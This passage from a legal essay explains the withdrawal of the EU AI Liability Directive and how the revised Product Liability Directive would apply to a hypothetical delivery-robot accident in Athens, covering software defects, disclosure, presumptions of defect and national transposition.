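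Voss warned against dropping the proposal, Euronews (2025) reported, and civil society organisations protested in an open letter to the Commission. In 2024 Voss had worried about overlap with the new product liability rules, but according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, he saw enough "loopholes" in them to justify going ahead with the proposal.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. This would be a good reason to replace the directive with a regulation,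 but not to go without common rules, since the Commission itself had warned in 2022 that companies and victims would then face 27 different liability regimes. The April 2026 version of the Parliament's history of the file lists no successor.

Frattone expects victims to lose more from the withdrawal than businesses. Companies would have needed advice on each country's liability law even with the directive, while victims have lost a way to get evidence and a presumption in their favour. Article 5 would also have required the Commission to monitor AI incidents and the use of the new rules, and to review within five years whether some operators should be strictly liable. Data from this monitoring might have helped settle the dispute between Nikolinakos and CCIA Europe about whether proof is a serious obstacle for victims.

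Nikolinakos published his book while the Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal, so his chapter on the proposal now describes a reform that did not happen. His criticism of national fault rules still applies because the proposal never changed them. In Greece, the pedestrian who sues the courier firm for carelessness must still prove that the firm's mistake caused the robot's movement, without relying on Article 4.

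## Defective products and software: the revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, which did become law, keeps manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. But it changes what counts as a product, how long the manufacturer stays responsible and how a victim can prove her case.

Nikolinakos's book compares the Commission's proposal with the positions of the Council and the Parliament, and discusses the text the Parliament approved in March 2024. The Council and the Parliament had reached a deal in December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The Parliament corrected the wording in September 2024, as the Council of the EU recorded, and the corrected text became the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024).

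The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. As first published, the directive applied the new rules to products marketed after that date and the old rules to products marketed before it, so neither covered a product launched on the day itself. A later correction fixed this, according to law firm Reed Smith's survey of the member states, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

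The robot in the Athens accident went on sale too early for the new rules to apply. Suppose instead that the courier firm buys an identical robot that first went on sale in 2027, that Greece has by then written the directive into its own law, and that the accident is otherwise the same.

### Software, updates and learning

The new definition of a product expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A business that develops software is therefore a manufacturer, and so is the provider of an AI system. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. But if the robot's manufacturer builds such software into its machine, it is responsible for that software.

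A digital service can also be a component of a product. If the robot cannot navigate without a live feed of street data, and the manufacturer controls the feed, the feed is a component of the robot. An ordinary internet connection is not a component, but a robot that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may be defective.

For the pedestrian, the most important change is to the manufacturer's defence that the robot was sound when it left the factory. Article 11 still generally allows this defence, but not where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. That includes updates the manufacturer supplies or allows another company to supply, but not software that a stranger installs merely because the robot's design makes this possible.

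Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after it goes on sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. If the robot learned to save time by passing very close to people, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody had programmed it to do so.

The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer may have to pay if its product becomes unsafe without one. If someone discovers a new security hole and the courier firm never installs the manufacturer's fix, the manufacturer may escape liability. In that case, the pedestrian would again have to prove that the courier firm was careless.

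The time limit fits less well with software that keeps changing. A claim normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, and ordinary updates do not restart this period. If a robot marketed in 2027 receives a faulty update in 2038, people injured by the robot as a result are too late to claim over it, though they might argue that the update is a separate product.

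Only a "substantial modification" starts a new period. Where product safety law sets no other test, this means a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment and that creates or increases a danger. A routine bug fix would not qualify, but an update that sent a pavement robot onto the road probably would. Since the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, such an update could also bring an older robot under the new law.

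### Whom the pedestrian can sue

The robot's manufacturer is liable for the whole machine, including any components added with its consent. If an outside company wrote the bad update with the manufacturer's consent, that company is also liable, and the pedestrian can claim the full sum from either. If the courier firm bought the update without the manufacturer's consent, the pedestrian would sue the software company, because its software is itself a product.

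A small software company can agree with the manufacturer in advance that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it for compensation paid to a victim. Such an agreement cannot reduce the victim's compensation.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, they can sue a fulfilment company, which stores and ships products for others. Distributors are liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that an average customer would take to be the seller.

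The courier firm is still not liable merely for using the robot. It would count as a manufacturer if it built robots for its own use, or if it substantially modified one outside the original manufacturer's control and put it into service.

### Which losses count

The pedestrian can recover the €400 for her phone as well as her €60,000, because the revised directive removes the €500 threshold. Emvalomenos (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, includes this removal in his summary of the changes for readers in Greece. Member states can also no longer cap a producer's total liability.

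She could claim for the phone even if she sometimes used it for work, because the directive excludes only property that people use exclusively for professional purposes. It is stricter about data, excluding any that is used for work. If the crash destroyed her holiday photos, she could claim the cost of recovering them, unless she had a back-up, but she could not claim for her clients' files. The Commission had proposed to exclude only data used exclusively for work, but legislators widened the exclusion because they feared too many lawsuits.

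Personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. If a doctor diagnosed her with post-traumatic stress after the collision, she could claim the cost of therapy, but a bad fright would not be enough. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Greek law already provides it in tort claims, so she would probably receive some in addition to the €60,400.

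### Disclosure by both sides

The pedestrian must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once she has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The limits on such an order, including the protection of trade secrets, are much like those in the AI Liability Directive.

The Commission's proposal gave this right only to claimants. Under the final law, a defendant can also obtain evidence if it shows that it needs the evidence to answer the claim. The manufacturer could ask for the pedestrian's phone records, the kind of request Kullas and Harta wanted the AI Liability Directive to allow.

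Courts can require companies to present evidence in an accessible form. According to the recitals, this evidence includes documents that a company has to compile specially. The manufacturer might have to produce a readable timeline of the robot's last ten seconds before the crash, even if it would rather hand over the raw sensor files. This should reduce what the pedestrian spends on an expert.

But Article 9 does not help her before she sues, when she most needs to know whether she has a case. It also does not cover evidence held by third parties. The courier firm may have the robot's journey records, but it is not a defendant in the product claim, so Greek procedural law would determine whether she can get them.

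### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 contains five rebuttable presumptions. It states what triggers each one but does not list ways to rebut them, so the last column of the table gives example rebuttals for the robot.

| What the court presumes | What triggers the presumption | How the manufacturer might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Prove by other means that the robot was safe |
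| Defect | The victim shows that the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Show that the breach did not make the robot less safe |
| Defect | The victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Show that the robot braked as early as a safe robot could have |
| Causal link | The robot is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Show from sensor records that the pedestrian fell before the robot reached her |
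| Defect, causal link or both | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the victim shows that what she cannot prove is likely | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove that the software worked |

The presumption about safety rules also applies to a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires. This partly addresses Hacker's complaint about the AI Liability Directive, that a company without logs has nothing to disclose.

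The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A robot that swerves into a queue at a bus stop would be almost as clear a case. A robot that fails to stop for someone stepping off the kerb is a harder case, because a robot with no defect might have hit her too.

### When proof is "excessively difficult"

For an opaque system, the last presumption matters most. The court considers how complex the product, technology and data are, and how hard the causal link is to trace. The recitals mention machine learning, and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

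The pedestrian has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty. She also does not have to describe the AI system's characteristics or explain how they make proof harder. Without this rule, she might have needed a software expert just to show the difficulty.

The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The Commission's proposal would also have required her to show that the product contributed to the damage, but the final law drops that condition. The recitals contrast "likely" with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. No article sets a threshold for "likely", so two judges could disagree about the same evidence.

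### The robot and the bad update

Suppose the update made the robot slower to recognise people stepping off a kerb. The pedestrian sues the manufacturer and presents a witness statement, her hospital records and the date of the update. If the court finds her claim plausible, the manufacturer has to disclose its test results and the robot's record of the crash. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

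Even if the manufacturer complies, she may be unable to tell from the files why the robot kept moving. She can then rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases. To show that a defect is likely, she might point out that the robot had used the same street for months without trouble and that complaints about its braking began after the update.

The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption by replaying the crash with the updated software and showing that the robot braked in time. If the rebuttal fails, the court would treat the robot as defective. It would also presume that the defect caused the harm, because running into people is typical of a robot that is slow to recognise them.

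She no longer has to compare the old software with the new. If the factory software was faulty, the robot was defective when sold. If the update introduced the fault, the manufacturer controlled the update. In both cases the manufacturer owes her €60,400 and any compensation for pain and suffering, though the court may award less if she stepped out without looking.

She would lose, however, if the robot was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The directive does not specify whether to compare the robot with a careful human courier or with other robots. The choice could matter, because a human might have noticed her even if no robot on the market would have. If the manufacturer later releases a better version, that alone does not prove that the one that hit her was defective.

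The manufacturer also has a defence if the most advanced knowledge accessible while it controlled the robot could not have revealed the defect. This defence will not cover a braking fault that an ordinary test would have found. It might cover strange behaviour that emerges only after months of learning, although the recital on unexpected behaviour suggests otherwise.

### Harms the directive leaves out

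A privacy breach, discrimination or the rejected job applicant's purely financial loss does not by itself give anyone a claim under the directive.

The directive compensates only damage suffered by natural persons. The courier firm cannot use it to recover lost business, and nobody can use it to claim for the defective robot itself.

Chatbots may cause more argument, because AI systems are products but, according to the recitals, information is not. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes. If a medical chatbot gave the same advice, the victim would say that the AI system was defective, and the company would reply that only the information was wrong. The directive does not clearly settle who is right.

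### Will there be more lawsuits?

Nikolinakos forecasts that the new regime may raise litigation risk, and other lawyers agree. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, predict more claims because the directive covers more products and losses and makes proof easier. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) warns that companies' exposure to litigation may grow significantly. But law firms sell advice on this risk, so their agreement is weak evidence. There are no cases yet to test the forecast, and many early accidents will still involve products that fall under the old rules.

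The end of the €500 threshold will matter more where national or EU law lets an organisation sue on behalf of many victims than in individual cases, since hardly anyone would sue over one €400 phone. If a faulty update wiped the photos from 100,000 phones and each owner paid €80 to recover them, the combined claim would be worth €8 million.

Software also makes it easier for one case to lead to others. Under the recitals, a court should be able to treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of the same software version arguably belongs to one series. Member states must also publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, which Freeman and colleagues think could encourage follow-on claims. The forecast is therefore more convincing for software with many users than for a single accident with an unusual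 machine.

Reed Smith points out that in many member states a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged, so claimants may be able to obtain them through disclosure. According to the *PLD Implementation Tracker*, the directive's disclosure duties and presumptions are particularly challenging for German law.

Many businesses also opposed shifting the burden of proof when the Commission consulted them. According to the recitals, the directive avoids a reversal, but for an opaque system the effect may be nearly the same. Once the court presumes a defect, a manufacturer that cannot explain its own neural network may lose for that reason. Still, the manufacturer can run the software thousands of times under different conditions, while the pedestrian has no way to run it. She also has to start a lawsuit before she can use Article 9, and she loses if the judge thinks a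 defect is merely possible.

### The deadline and Greece

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Reed Smith reports that Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Five days before the deadline, Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill.

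Greece appears to be further behind. In late summer, Reed Smith listed it among the countries with no known public progress, along with Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. The Legal 500's 2026 guide to Greek AI law says that Law 2251/1994, which implements the 1985 Directive, still applies. A 2026 Greek consumer protection bill transposes six other directives but not the revised Product Liability Directive, according to its title in the Hellenic Parliament's *Έκθεση επί του νομοσχεδίου*.

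A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If Greece misses the deadline, the pedestrian cannot use Article 10 directly against the manufacturer, even if the robot went on sale after 9 December. A Greek judge would have to interpret existing Greek law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The judge might then be able to treat software as a product, but probably could not ignore a €500 threshold written into the statute. The pedestrian could also bring a second lawsuit against the Greek state for losses caused by its delay.

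Even among states that act in time, the rules will differ somewhat. States generally may not give victims more or less protection than the directive does, but it lets them deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Finland plans to keep doing so. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), business leaders and lawyers at a Brussels roundtable in March 2026 warned that such differences could themselves increase litigation risk.
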